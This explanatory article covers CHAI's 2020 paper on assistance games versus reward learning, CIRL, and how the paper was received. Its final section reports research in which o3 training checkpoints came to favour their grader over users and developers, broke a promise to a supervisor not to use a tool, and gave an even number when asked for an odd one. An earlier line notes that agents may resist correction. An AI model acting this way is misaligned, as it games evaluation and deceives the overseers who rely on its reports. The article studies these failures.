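# CHAI's 2020 paper "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning" and its reception

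## What are reward learning and assistance?

"Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning" is a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and nine co-authors, including Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. Most of the ten worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley. They argued that an AI system should use a single decision rule both to learn what people want and to act on it, rather than learning first and acting in a separate step. This would let the system act while it is still learning and plan around what it expects to learn later.

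The underlying model predates the paper, Shah said in a 2022 interview on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. He said the paper aimed to explain why the existing models deserved more attention than the field's other options. This account is based on that interview and later papers that discuss the work.

### Reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a machine (usually called an agent) repeatedly acts and receives a number. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. An algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total. The reward function has to capture everything the designer cares about, because the algorithm optimises nothing else.

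As Shah put it to TalkRL, reinforcement learning treats the reward function as a statement of the best behaviour in every circumstance that could arise, and no designer writing one by hand has checked every circumstance. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) made famous a failure in the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but they also gave the agent reward for hitting green blocks along the track. Under that rule, as DeepMind (2020) explains, the best policy was to go in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) borrows a similar example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. If a vacuum robot gets reward for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

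Experts award points along the way, such as for green blocks, because an accurate measure of success often gives an agent too little to learn from. If the only scores are 1 for finishing and 0 for everything else, an agent that never finishes can't tell what it did right. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe the usual method for designing the denser substitute as ad hoc trial and error.

### Learning the reward from people

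The alternative is to have the machine infer the reward function from human feedback. People then only have to say what the system should do in specific situations, rather than write a rule for every case. They can demonstrate the task, compare two attempts at it, or correct an action.

Inverse reinforcement learning works from demonstrations. Planning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour, and inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way, from observed behaviour to the reward function that the behaviour seems to serve. Write θ (theta) for the unknown parameters of the human's reward function. In the Bayesian version, the machine starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each possible θ, and updates it:

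P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ) × P(θ)

The middle term is the human model, the machine's assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on what the person wants. The simplest assumption is that people act optimally. A looser one is that they are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. A machine that assumes people act at random learns nothing from watching them, while one that assumes they act perfectly cannot distinguish between the many values of θ that predict exactly the same behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the assumed noise level in simulation and found that the machine did best at an intermediate level.

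Comparisons require less of the human, who does not need to know how to do the task. The person watches two clips of an agent and picks the better one. After many such choices, a reward model, which learns to predict the person's judgements, can score clips that nobody has watched. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base their research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

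With either kind of feedback, one component usually estimates the reward, and another then plans or trains against that estimate. Leike and colleagues recommend this division, which they describe as separating the "What?" from the "How?". It lets developers inspect the learned reward to see what the agent is optimising, and plug in a more capable agent without starting again. In the 2020 paper's formal version, as Shah described it on TalkRL, the first component can pass on a whole probability distribution over reward functions, and the second then maximises expected reward under that distribution. The second component can therefore take uncertainty about the reward into account, but it cannot plan to improve the estimate.

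### The assistance game

Unlike reward learning, assistance has no hand-over. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistance game as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function whose parameters only the human knows at the start. The table lists the parts of the game and illustrates them with a toy example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a human and then a robot each act once to make office supplies.

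| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples the human owns, and which round it is |
| Aᴴ | The human's actions | Make two items: two paperclips, two staples, or one of each |
| Aᴿ | The machine's actions | Make 90 of one item, or 50 of each |
| T | How likely each next state is, given the current state and both actions | New items join the pile |
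| θ | Parameters of the human's reward, hidden from the machine | A number from 0 to 1, the weight on paperclips |
| P₀ | Distribution over starting states and θ, including the prior over θ | Every value of θ equally likely |
| R | The shared reward | θ × paperclips made + (1 − θ) × staples made |
| γ | Discount factor from 0 to 1, how much later rewards count | 1, so both rounds count in full |

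Play starts with a draw of the initial state and θ. The human sees both, the machine only the state. At each step the two players choose actions, both receive the same reward, and the world moves to its next state. The goal is a pair of policies with the highest expected total:

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

Only the human's policy can depend on θ, so the machine's policy has to depend on the history of states and actions, which contains evidence about θ. The formula includes no separate reward for learning θ, so learning helps only because a machine that knows more about θ can collect more reward.

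θ does not have to be a taste for stationery. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that in a coding task it could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass. And although θ stays fixed in the original game, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let it change from round to round, so that the human's preferences can shift during play.

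From the machine's side, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice, the agent sees the state, picks an action, collects a reward, and moves to a new state whose probability depends only on the old state and the action. In a POMDP, the agent can't see all of the state. A doctor treating an illness before the diagnosis is certain faces something similar. The doctor assigns probabilities to the possible illnesses, revises them as symptoms appear, and may order a test, which cures nothing itself, because the result will improve the treatment.

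An assistance problem can be translated into a single-agent POMDP in two steps, which Shah sketched on TalkRL. The first treats θ as a hidden part of the state. The second treats the human's behaviour as part of how the world changes, in a way that depends on θ. The agent can then learn from watching the human as it would from any other evidence. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the 2020 paper with showing that finding the best assistant for a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving such a problem, which they call the assistance POMDP. Fixing the human policy is a substantial condition, because someone has to supply that policy and the solution is only optimal for people who follow it.

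### From hidden goals to CIRL

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) presented the first full version of the idea. Its purpose was more modest. It sought a general theory of helpful software to replace assistants hand-built for each application. In its model, a user picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to reach on a computer. The assistant sees everything the user does but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant may choose to do nothing. If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary Markov decision process. Since it doesn't, it faces one of several such processes and can only infer which one from the user's actions.

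Fern and colleagues called these problems hidden-goal MDPs and noted that they are a special case of POMDPs. They tried the approach on people in two game-like environments and on folder navigation, and the assistants substantially reduced the users' effort. The model treats the human as a fixed policy, which gives the probability of each action for a given state and goal. The policy can be a poor one, but it doesn't change because a machine is trying to learn from it.

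The 2016 CHAI paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player in a game with the robot, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the method the paper set out to repair. The paper found two flaws in using the original method to give machines their goals. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the inferred reward as its own will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the human's reward the robot's objective, so that what the robot learns only makes it better at serving that objective.

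The second, deeper flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person is doing the task as though nobody were watching. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the CIRL paper's lead author, said in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, that people who know a new robot is observing them will probably behave differently, often to be more informative. For example, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher explains the steps and shows where the spare beans are, and a good pupil asks what the button with the steam symbol does.

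The office-supplies game shows how much a human can gain by teaching the robot. Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the human and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human gives up 0.02 by making one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is a gain of 4.1.

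Making staples in both rounds is worth 92(1 − θ) and making a mixture in both rounds is worth 51, so the mixture is better once θ passes 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it stops being the best choice above 51/92. A person acting alone would make a mixture only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the general result as a theorem: performing a task perfectly is not always the best way to demonstrate it. They also tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward settings, where demonstrations designed to inform the robot beat expert demonstrations on every measure they used. The demonstrators were algorithms, so the test shows what a good teacher could gain but not whether ordinary people teach this way.

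CIRL also changed the output. Inverse reinforcement learning produces an estimate of the reward, whereas solving a CIRL game produces a policy for helping, which uses the machine's belief about θ. The CIRL paper supports this reading by proving that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ, so the machine can forget the rest of the history. However, finding that pair requires a single imaginary coordinator to choose both players' policies, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can program the human's policy.

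On this point the 2020 paper is closer to Fern than to CIRL. As Shah described it on TalkRL, the human is part of the environment and behaves in a way that depends on θ. This makes the problem easier to pose, since only the machine's policy has to be found. The human can still teach, but only if whoever writes the human model includes teaching in it.

### How a system is trained and what it does

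Readers who know how chatbots are built will probably think of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Human annotators then judge its responses, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to score well on that model. RLHF learns a reward and then optimises it, so it looks like what the 2020 paper argues against.

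Shah resisted that reading when the TalkRL host suggested it. Learning from human feedback is a way to train a system, whereas the paper is mostly about what the trained system does. Training on such feedback could produce a system that settles on a guess about what the user wants and then pursues it, or one that acts as though it were playing an assistance game, asking when a request is unclear and adjusting as it watches the user work. The division between "What?" and "How?" in Leike and colleagues' proposal is also a division within training, so it does not determine how the finished agent will treat its user.

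Later work has, with some reason, treated assistance games as a way of training. Laidlaw and colleagues present them as a replacement for RLHF. They argue that RLHF, as developers practise it, rewards highly rated single responses and so discourages clarifying questions and hedged answers. If they are right, the training method pushes behaviour away from assistance. But that is an empirical claim about one way of collecting feedback, and someone could accept it and keep RLHF but change how annotators rate conversations.

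The paper's argument doesn't depend on any training method. It defines the two kinds of agent mathematically, supposes that each is optimal by its own definition, and compares them to determine which one people should want. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues summarise the result as showing that an assistant of this sort "would be able to better satisfy human preferences" than traditional reward learning algorithms. The comparison is between ideal agents, and Shah said explicitly that the paper left aside how to build one.

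## What can an assistive agent do that a reward learner cannot?

Shah told TalkRL that assistance has its benefits because it combines learning and acting in one system, which can then plan around what it will learn later. In the POMDP version of the problem, assistance differs from reward learning by one symbol.

### Planning with a belief that will change

The robot sees the state s but not θ, so it holds a belief b, which gives a probability for every possible θ. Each time the human takes an action a, the robot uses the human model, π_H, to update that belief:

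b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π_H(a | s, θ)

Suppose a robot thinks Alice is equally likely to be making a pie or a soup. (The numbers in this and later examples are illustrative and don't come from the paper.) People making a pie reach for the flour 60% of the time, and people making soup do so 5% of the time. If Alice takes the flour, the weights become 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for pie and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for soup, so the probability of a pie rises to 0.30 / 0.325, or about 92%.

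To choose its own action, the robot scores each option by the reward it brings now plus the value V of the best continuation:

Q(s, b, aᴿ) = E[ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ V(s′, b′) ]

The robot evaluates the future using b′, the belief it will have by then, so an action can be worth taking because it leads to a better-informed belief or because it will be useful whatever the robot learns.

A planner that receives a finished estimate from another module has b where the assistive agent has b′. It expects to learn nothing more, so it can average the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and plan as if the average were the true reward. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, reach the same result as a limiting case. They study an agent that will learn the true reward later, and find that as the time of learning approaches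 infinity, the agent can't do better than maximise the average.

### Reward learning as a special case

The 2020 paper found that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted form of assistance, which it called two-phase communicative assistance. "Two-phase" means roughly that the robot and the human communicate first, and then the robot acts. Turner and colleagues, who build on the paper's definitions, explain that "communicative" means the human's actions only convey information and do not affect how the world changes.

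A reward-learning problem can be written as an assistance problem in which the robot's first-phase actions are the learner's questions and the human's actions are the answers. No information arrives in the second phase, so the belief after each step, b′, equals the belief before it, b, and a planner can hold its belief fixed without error.

Assistance subsumes reward learning in the sense that an assistive agent can follow any plan a reward learner can, and can also ask questions at any time. Its best plan is therefore at least as good, provided both agents start with the same prior and human model and both find their best plan. An assistive system built in practice might still not beat a well-engineered reward learner, and a wrong human model would mislead both.

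### A plan that waits for an answer

Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess would probably be wrong. All three pies use the same crust, so the robot can make the crust, wait for Alice, ask which filling she wants and add it. A reward learner can't follow this plan because it has to ask all its questions before it starts acting.

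Suppose the three fillings are equally likely, the right pie gives a reward of 10, and each hour until delivery reduces the reward by 2. The crust takes an hour and the filling half an hour, and Alice gets home after an hour. Asking takes no time, and not baking gives a reward of 0.

| Plan | Delivery | Value if a wrong pie is worth 0 | Value if a wrong pie is worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the crust, then ask | 1.5 hours | 7 | 7 |
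| Wait for Alice, ask, then bake | 2.5 hours | 5 | 5 |
| Guess a filling | 1.5 hours | 0.33 | −3 |
| Bake nothing | Never | 0 | 0 |

The assistive robot asks Alice a question only when her answer is worth the wait. If a wrong pie is worth 0 and Alice will be away for more than about four hours and twenty minutes, waiting loses more reward than her answer would add, so the robot does better to guess.

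The paper explains why it doesn't work to let the two modules take turns, with ten steps of learning, ten of acting, and so on. Shah said the paper named this approach interactive reward learning because people suggested it so often.

When the learning module and the controller take turns, a good result can depend on the schedule. Suppose a wrong pie is worth 0. While Alice is out, guessing is slightly better than baking nothing, so the controller starts an apple pie by making the crust. If the learning module's turn comes just as Alice walks in, the robot learns that she wants cherry, switches, and still gets 7. But it made the crust for a bad reason, because it was only guessing that she wanted apple. If the learning turn had come ten minutes later, the robot would already have been adding the apples.

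If a wrong pie is worth −5, guessing is worth −3, so a controller that ignores future answers doesn't make the crust. The robot waits until Alice gets home, asks her, and starts from scratch, for a total of 5. The assistive plan still yields 7 because it never involves serving a wrong pie. The two approaches differ once a wrong pie is worth less than −0.5.

A more cautious controller doesn't help. Shah noted that a reward learner could maximise its worst-case reward instead of its expected reward. This controller would never start the crust, because a guess is worth −3 in the worst case even when a wrong pie is worth 0.

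A designer could fix the problem by telling the controller that an answer will arrive in an hour and what that answer might be. The robot would then make the crust first. But that controller plans with b′, so it is an assistive agent whose code is split into two parts. An assistive agent can have separate modules. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that separates prediction from action, and its planner uses the predictions.

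Fern and colleagues' assistants used another fix that takes less computation, in which the controller assumes that all its uncertainty will disappear after its next action. This controller still makes the crust, since a crust is useful for every pie. However, it will never give up reward to gain information. Suppose the crust is ready, Alice is home, and interrupting her reduces the reward by 0.5. Finishing the right pie from here is worth 9, so the controller values asking at 8.5. It values waiting a minute at 8.97, because it assumes the filling will be known by then. So it waits, and a minute later it makes the same calculation and waits again. Fern and colleagues noted that when the goal is very uncertain, their rule often leads the assistant to do nothing, and they suggested adding some look-ahead search where information is worth gathering.

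The crust is an instance of a more general result. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that can't ask anything but has a fixed probability p, at each step, of being told the true reward function. They prove that until then it should act as though its reward for being in state s were

R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V*(s)]

The first expectation is the average reward for being in s. The second is the most reward the agent could get from s once it knew the human's reward function, averaged over all the reward functions the human might have. A bare crust scores low on the first, since nobody ordered one, and high on the second. Turner and colleagues give the example of an empty restaurant, which prepares for a range of orders before any customer arrives. They also warn that seeking such flexibility can be a bad idea when an agent shares its environment with people, because the agent may prevent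 them from correcting it.

### Questions worth asking

A reward learner can ask questions too, which the paper calls active reward learning. In Shah's example, a household robot that has just started up asks its owner what time to make dinner. Later it asks what colour the owner would paint the house, and then where the owner would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. All of these questions are about θ, so asking any of them helps a module whose only job is to estimate θ.

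A person wouldn't ask about the Martians, because the answer will probably never be needed. But predicting which situations will come up is part of planning, and the learning module has no access to the plans.

In decision theory, the value of a question is how much better the robot expects to act once it has the answer, minus the inconvenience of asking. Suppose the dinner question and the Martian question each have eight equally likely answers, so that either answer removes three bits of uncertainty about θ. Knowing the dinner time might be worth 2 every day. Knowing the hiding place might be worth 1,000 in an invasion, but if the chance of an invasion is one in a million, the answer is worth 0.001, which is probably less than the inconvenience of giving it.

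A good designer could have the learning module score questions by the reward they will eventually bring in, and it too would then skip the question about Martians. But a two-phase learner can't ask questions once it starts acting, so it has to decide beforehand whether to ask about each unlikely event. An assistive robot can wait and, as Shah said, ask about aliens if they become likely to land soon.

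### Learning while helping

An assistive robot can also learn without asking questions. In Shah's example, it begins by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is useful for almost anything the human might want. Meanwhile, the human starts collecting ingredients for a pie. The robot notices and fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater.

How soon the agent should fetch the bowl depends on how confident it is about what Alice is making. Suppose fetching the bowl is worth 1 to her if she is making a pie and −2 if she is making soup, because the bowl would be in her way. At even odds, fetching it has an expected value of −0.5. Once she has taken the flour and the probability of a pie is 92%, the expected value is about 0.76.

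Inverse reinforcement learning also learns from behaviour, but the robot doesn't help while it watches. Shah said it normally assumes full demonstrations of the task, usually given by a person controlling the robot remotely, and the robot acts only in later episodes. Such a robot could watch someone make an entire cake and then help with the next one.

Fern and colleagues tested help of this kind in a simulated kitchen. Twelve computer science students cooked dishes from eight recipes while an assistant, which did not know the recipe, opened shelves and fetched ingredients. The researchers didn't let it pour anything into the bowl, because nobody could undo that. One version of the assistant cut users' actions by 54% and another by 64%, compared with the fewest a person could have managed alone. The better version started helping earlier, while the other tended to wait until one recipe was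 much more likely than the rest.

Unlike the kitchen study, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) compared its method with a two-stage system. In one task, people used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a bite of food on a plate. The usual two-stage method, called predict-then-act, works out which bite the person wants and then helps with that one. It took an average of 29.4 seconds to predict the bite with enough confidence to start helping, and helped for only 31% of the time. The paper's own method treated the goal as the hidden part of a POMDP. It turned the fork the right way and moved towards all the bites while the goal was still uncertain. With this method, users reached their goals faster and used the joystick less, and they preferred it for this task.

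The study by Javdani and colleagues is good evidence for acting before the goal is clear, but it supports only part of the 2020 paper's argument. Predict-then-act has to settle on a single goal, whereas the 2020 paper's reward learner can pass on a whole distribution. Javdani and colleagues also simplified the problem by assuming that all uncertainty was about to disappear, so their robot never deliberately gathered information. It didn't need to, because the person's joystick movements kept providing it.

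Ordinary behaviour doesn't always reveal the goal, though. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a block-building task with two possible target shapes. The first needs the next block at the side. The second needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the human acts as if alone, so it expects a block at the side with certainty if the human wants the first shape and with probability one half if the human wants the second. If the robot initially gives the first shape probability b, seeing a block at the side raises that to 2b/(1 + b). A starting probability of 0.3 rises only to 0.46, so the robot builds the second shape. It would also build the second shape after seeing a block on top, so a human who wants the first has no move that will prevent this.

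Their solution is to change the human model so that the robot expects people to choose actions that inform it. The failure comes from the human model, so combining learning and acting does not prevent it. A robot that could ask a question would also avoid the failure.

### The cost of finding the best plan

The argument compares ideal agents, and Shah said an ideal assistant is intractable to compute. It has to keep a probability for every reward function Alice could have, update all of them as it watches her, and plan for everything it might see. The pie problem has three possible values of θ and one useful question, so it fits in a small table. If a human and a robot each have ten possible actions, ten steps allow 10²⁰ histories, any of which could leave the robot with a different belief.

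Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistant is PSPACE-complete, even if the world itself contains no randomness. This makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method solves every case quickly. Efficient methods do exist for ordinary Markov decision processes, in which the agent knows the goal.

The proof relies on contrived cases in which the user's actions reveal almost nothing until it is too late. Fern and colleagues also found easier cases, such as one in which the assistant only makes suggestions that a competent user can ignore without penalty. A simple rule is to suggest the action that suits the largest share of the goals that are still possible. Each rejection then eliminates goals that held at least half of the remaining probability. With 1,024 equally likely goals, the user will reject at most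 ten suggestions.

CIRL is harder still to solve because it also has to find the human's policy. Its original solution method has to choose an action for the human under every possible θ at once. With three actions and 20 values of θ, that means considering about 3.5 billion combinations at each step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the human already knows θ. The 2020 paper avoids it by taking the human's policy as given. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac write that even with the improvement by Malik and colleagues, the planning is too slow to do while the robot is working with someone.

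Real assistants therefore have to approximate, and the approximations may not rank in the same order as the ideal agents. For example, Javdani and colleagues had people wrap gifts with a robot. People spent less time idle and less time in collision with the robot under the POMDP method than under predict-then-act. But the results for total time were mixed, because predict-then-act could use better motion-planning software once it had selected a goal.

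## Did the paper change CHAI's direction?

CHAI's researchers published their first assistance game in 2016, the year the centre opened, and by 2020 the idea was already central to its programme. The 2020 paper therefore did not mark a switch from reward learning to assistance, as its title could suggest. Two years after the paper, its lead author had no plans to take the work further.

### The programme before the paper

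*Progress Report* (Russell, September 2020) reviewed CHAI's first four years and contrasted two models of AI. In the "standard model", a machine pursues a fixed objective, which its designers assume they have stated completely and correctly. Russell's example was social media software that selects content to achieve a goal such as keeping users engaged. In CHAI's "new model", the machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer. The machine is explicitly uncertain what that future is and treats human behaviour as evidence about it.

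Russell called the assistance game one formal version of the new model. CHAI had already used assistance games to study when a machine would let people switch it off, and how a machine could treat a designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted. Russell's book *Human Compatible* presented the new model to general readers in 2019.

CHAI had been arguing against fixed objectives, whereas the 2020 paper argues against reward learning. A reward learner already has much of what Russell's new model requires, since it starts out uncertain and learns from people. But it lacks the flow of information about preferences "from human to machine at runtime", which Russell listed as a key characteristic of the new model. The paper makes a detailed case for that one feature.

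Russell gave the paper a modest place in the review. The eighth of the 14 outputs he listed, "Theoretical unification of preference learning methods", covered two papers. One was on assistance POMDPs, under review but not yet public, and is almost certainly "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning". Russell wrote that the two frameworks captured a great many existing methods, and that useful behaviours emerged as solutions to the problem, so designers did not have to program them in.

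### The companion paper

The other paper under that heading, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), was about how to interpret evidence. It is fairly clear what a robot should learn when someone picks the better of two clips, but less clear when someone pushes its arm away or switches it off. The paper proposed treating all such behaviour as a choice that is roughly rational given the person's reward function.

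To interpret the choice, the robot needs to know the set of options C that the person was choosing from. It also needs a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into a trajectory, meaning a course of behaviour for the robot. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where r is the person's reward function, β measures how rational the person is, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

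The person can press the off switch, which keeps the robot where it is, or do nothing, which lets it carry on. Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug and puts a 50% probability on its owner minding. Carrying on is worth −2 if the owner minds and 1 if not, and stopping is worth 0 either way. With β = 1, an owner who minds presses the switch 88% of the time, and one who doesn't mind presses it 27% of the time. A press then raises the robot's probability that the owner minds from 50% to 77%. With β = 3, a press raises it to 95%.

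The same method covers demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and even a carpet with no footprints, which suggests that people have been walking around it. Jeon and colleagues also pointed out that the type of feedback a person chooses is informative, because someone who switches a robot off could have corrected its path instead. The weakness is that the robot usually has to guess which options the person had in mind, and it may learn the wrong reward if it guesses wrong.

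Assistance and reward learning both need a model of the human, and reward-rational choice can provide one for either, though Jeon and colleagues presented it as a formalism for reward learning. Anca Dragan co-wrote both their paper and "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning."

CHAI's researchers kept working on both assistance and reward learning. Shah and his co-authors presented the assistance paper at a workshop on cooperative AI in late 2020, where it won a best-paper award. Five of its ten authors also had papers on reward learning at the same workshop. These covered how to compare reward functions, how to test algorithms that learn them, and what happens when the people being observed are irrational.

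### How much of CHAI worked on assistance

Outsiders associated CHAI with assistance before the 2020 paper was public. After attending the centre's annual workshop, Flint described a programme to rebuild the basic problems of AI around assistance games in *Our take on CHAI’s research agenda in under 1500 words*. Flint added that people often mistook CIRL, one approach to one kind of assistance game, for the whole agenda.

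Shah called this a great summary, but said it covered the agenda that Russell talked about most. Others at CHAI worked on different problems, especially ones with several people or several AI systems. Shah liked CIRL because it formalized assistance over a series of decisions. He regarded its algorithm and results about teaching as examples of what the formalism could do, and said they "certainly aren't striking at the core of AI alignment". He thought the 2020 paper was clearer about the general benefits of assistance, and that most of CHAI shared his view.

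Flint also worried that the approach treats people as agents with definite objectives. Shah agreed that this would be a fair criticism of a plan to compute the best pair of strategies for a CIRL game and literally run them, because CIRL assumes a fixed reward function, but people change. He did not see why the criticism would apply to intelligent AI systems in general.

In October 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander described CHAI as focusing on assistance games in his Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the 2020 paper and a CHAI doctoral student whose advisers included Russell, replied that it was a mistake to treat CHAI as a single agent with a single agenda. He estimated that fewer than half of its people focused on the safety of very advanced AI. Of those, perhaps three-quarters worked on something related to learning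 human values, and perhaps a quarter worked on CIRL. By those estimates, fewer than one in eight people at CHAI worked on CIRL.

Chan was not working on CIRL either, partly because he agreed with some of its critics. He mentioned an informal survey by another student in which two-thirds of respondents sided more with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of those critics, than with Russell. Borrowing a metaphor from Shah, he called CIRL "math poetry" about what people want an AI to do, and said he wouldn't try to implement it as an algorithm.

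These are one student's rough numbers, but they are consistent with what Shah had said. Researchers could like assistance as a description of good behaviour and still work on something else. In 2020, Russell planned to extend assistance games to many people and many machines, and then to build practical systems such as personal assistants and recommender systems. He thought the field was unlikely to abandon the standard model without convincing evidence that the new one could replace it in practice.

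### Why Shah moved on

By September 2020 Shah had accepted a job at DeepMind. In his 2022 TalkRL interview he still endorsed the paper's point but planned no more research on it. He gave his main reason in an online comment, where he called assistance games "a pretty great framework" but doubted they would solve the problem if advanced AI came from scaled-up deep learning. He would have been excited to work on them if advanced AI had looked likely to come from explicit planning or search algorithms.

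A programmer who writes a planner decides how it reasons, and can give it a belief about θ and make it update that belief. In deep learning, training searches through a vast number of possible programs for one that scores well. The scores constrain what the program does on the training inputs, but many programs behave the same way on those inputs. Only some of them keep track of what the human might want and learn from what the human does.

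A chatbot that asks which file the user means might do so because the answer would change what it does next, or because asking questions after vague requests scored well in training. Both versions would get the same score but could behave very differently on a request unlike any in the training data. Shah said that trying to solve this problem leads to many of the research directions that other alignment researchers already pursue.

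In about 2023, a critic wrote that Russell's agenda was widely seen as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning, and cited Shah in support. Shah rejected that reading. As he had on TalkRL, he distinguished what an AI system should do, which assistance games address, from how to build a system that does it. Developers could therefore use deep learning to solve assistance games, as he had done with CHAI colleagues. But he thought the question of how to build such systems was more pressing, and said it was reasonable to take him as "mildly against" work on assistance games.

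Shah also said that ChatGPT and its competitors had turned out "very assistance-flavored". He counted this as a successful prediction, but thought it unlikely that CHAI's work on CIRL had done much to cause it.

Another participant in the discussion asked Alex Turner, lead author on the 2022 side effects paper. Turner answered, with moderate confidence, that assistance games were mostly irrelevant to deep learning. The participant who relayed his answer disagreed, arguing that CIRL-type work is possible with deep learning to the extent that anything is.

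One of Chan's early projects supports the participant, at least for small problems. As a CHAI intern in 2017, Chan studied a robot that helps someone who is still discovering their own preferences, such as whether they like durian. The robot needs beliefs about the person's beliefs, which made the problem too large for the usual POMDP methods in most cases. Chan instead used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network with a memory on five kinds of simulated human. In some of the environments, he ran a conventional solver for hours and confirmed that the network had found the best policy. This check is only possible when the problem is small and the researcher has written the human model.

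Looking back on this project in 2026, Chan wrote that formalisms like assistance games "never really saw much traction". He thought they were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. By 2022 the default was RLHF, a much cruder method in which no human acts alongside the AI. Research on assistance games has continued, including the 2025 paper by Laidlaw and colleagues and the 2026 papers by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues and by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac.

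### What a trained model learns to pursue

Shah's argument raises the question of which programs training finds. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI investigated whether models learn to please their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They studied checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

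A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. The researchers separated the two by changing what the models believed. They trained two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure was

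gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the style when users prefer it)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to describe both parties because, when they described only one in early trials, the models assumed the other wanted the same thing.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the researchers set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. They also tested the method on models they had trained to please one known party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time.

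They then applied the method to honesty. In this test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

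In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred. The late checkpoint therefore usually broke its promise when it had learned that its developers preferred honesty and its grader preferred results.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a case that is clear without statistics. The team asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

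The late checkpoint resembles an assistive agent in that its behaviour depends on what it believes someone wants, but that someone is the grader rather than the person it should be assisting. More training may not fix this. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that predicts its grader correctly will score as well as one that does what its developers intend, so their scores don't distinguish them. This is a case of the problem Shah described. However, the results cover a narrow set of tasks and don't show how often the released version of o3 behaves this way.

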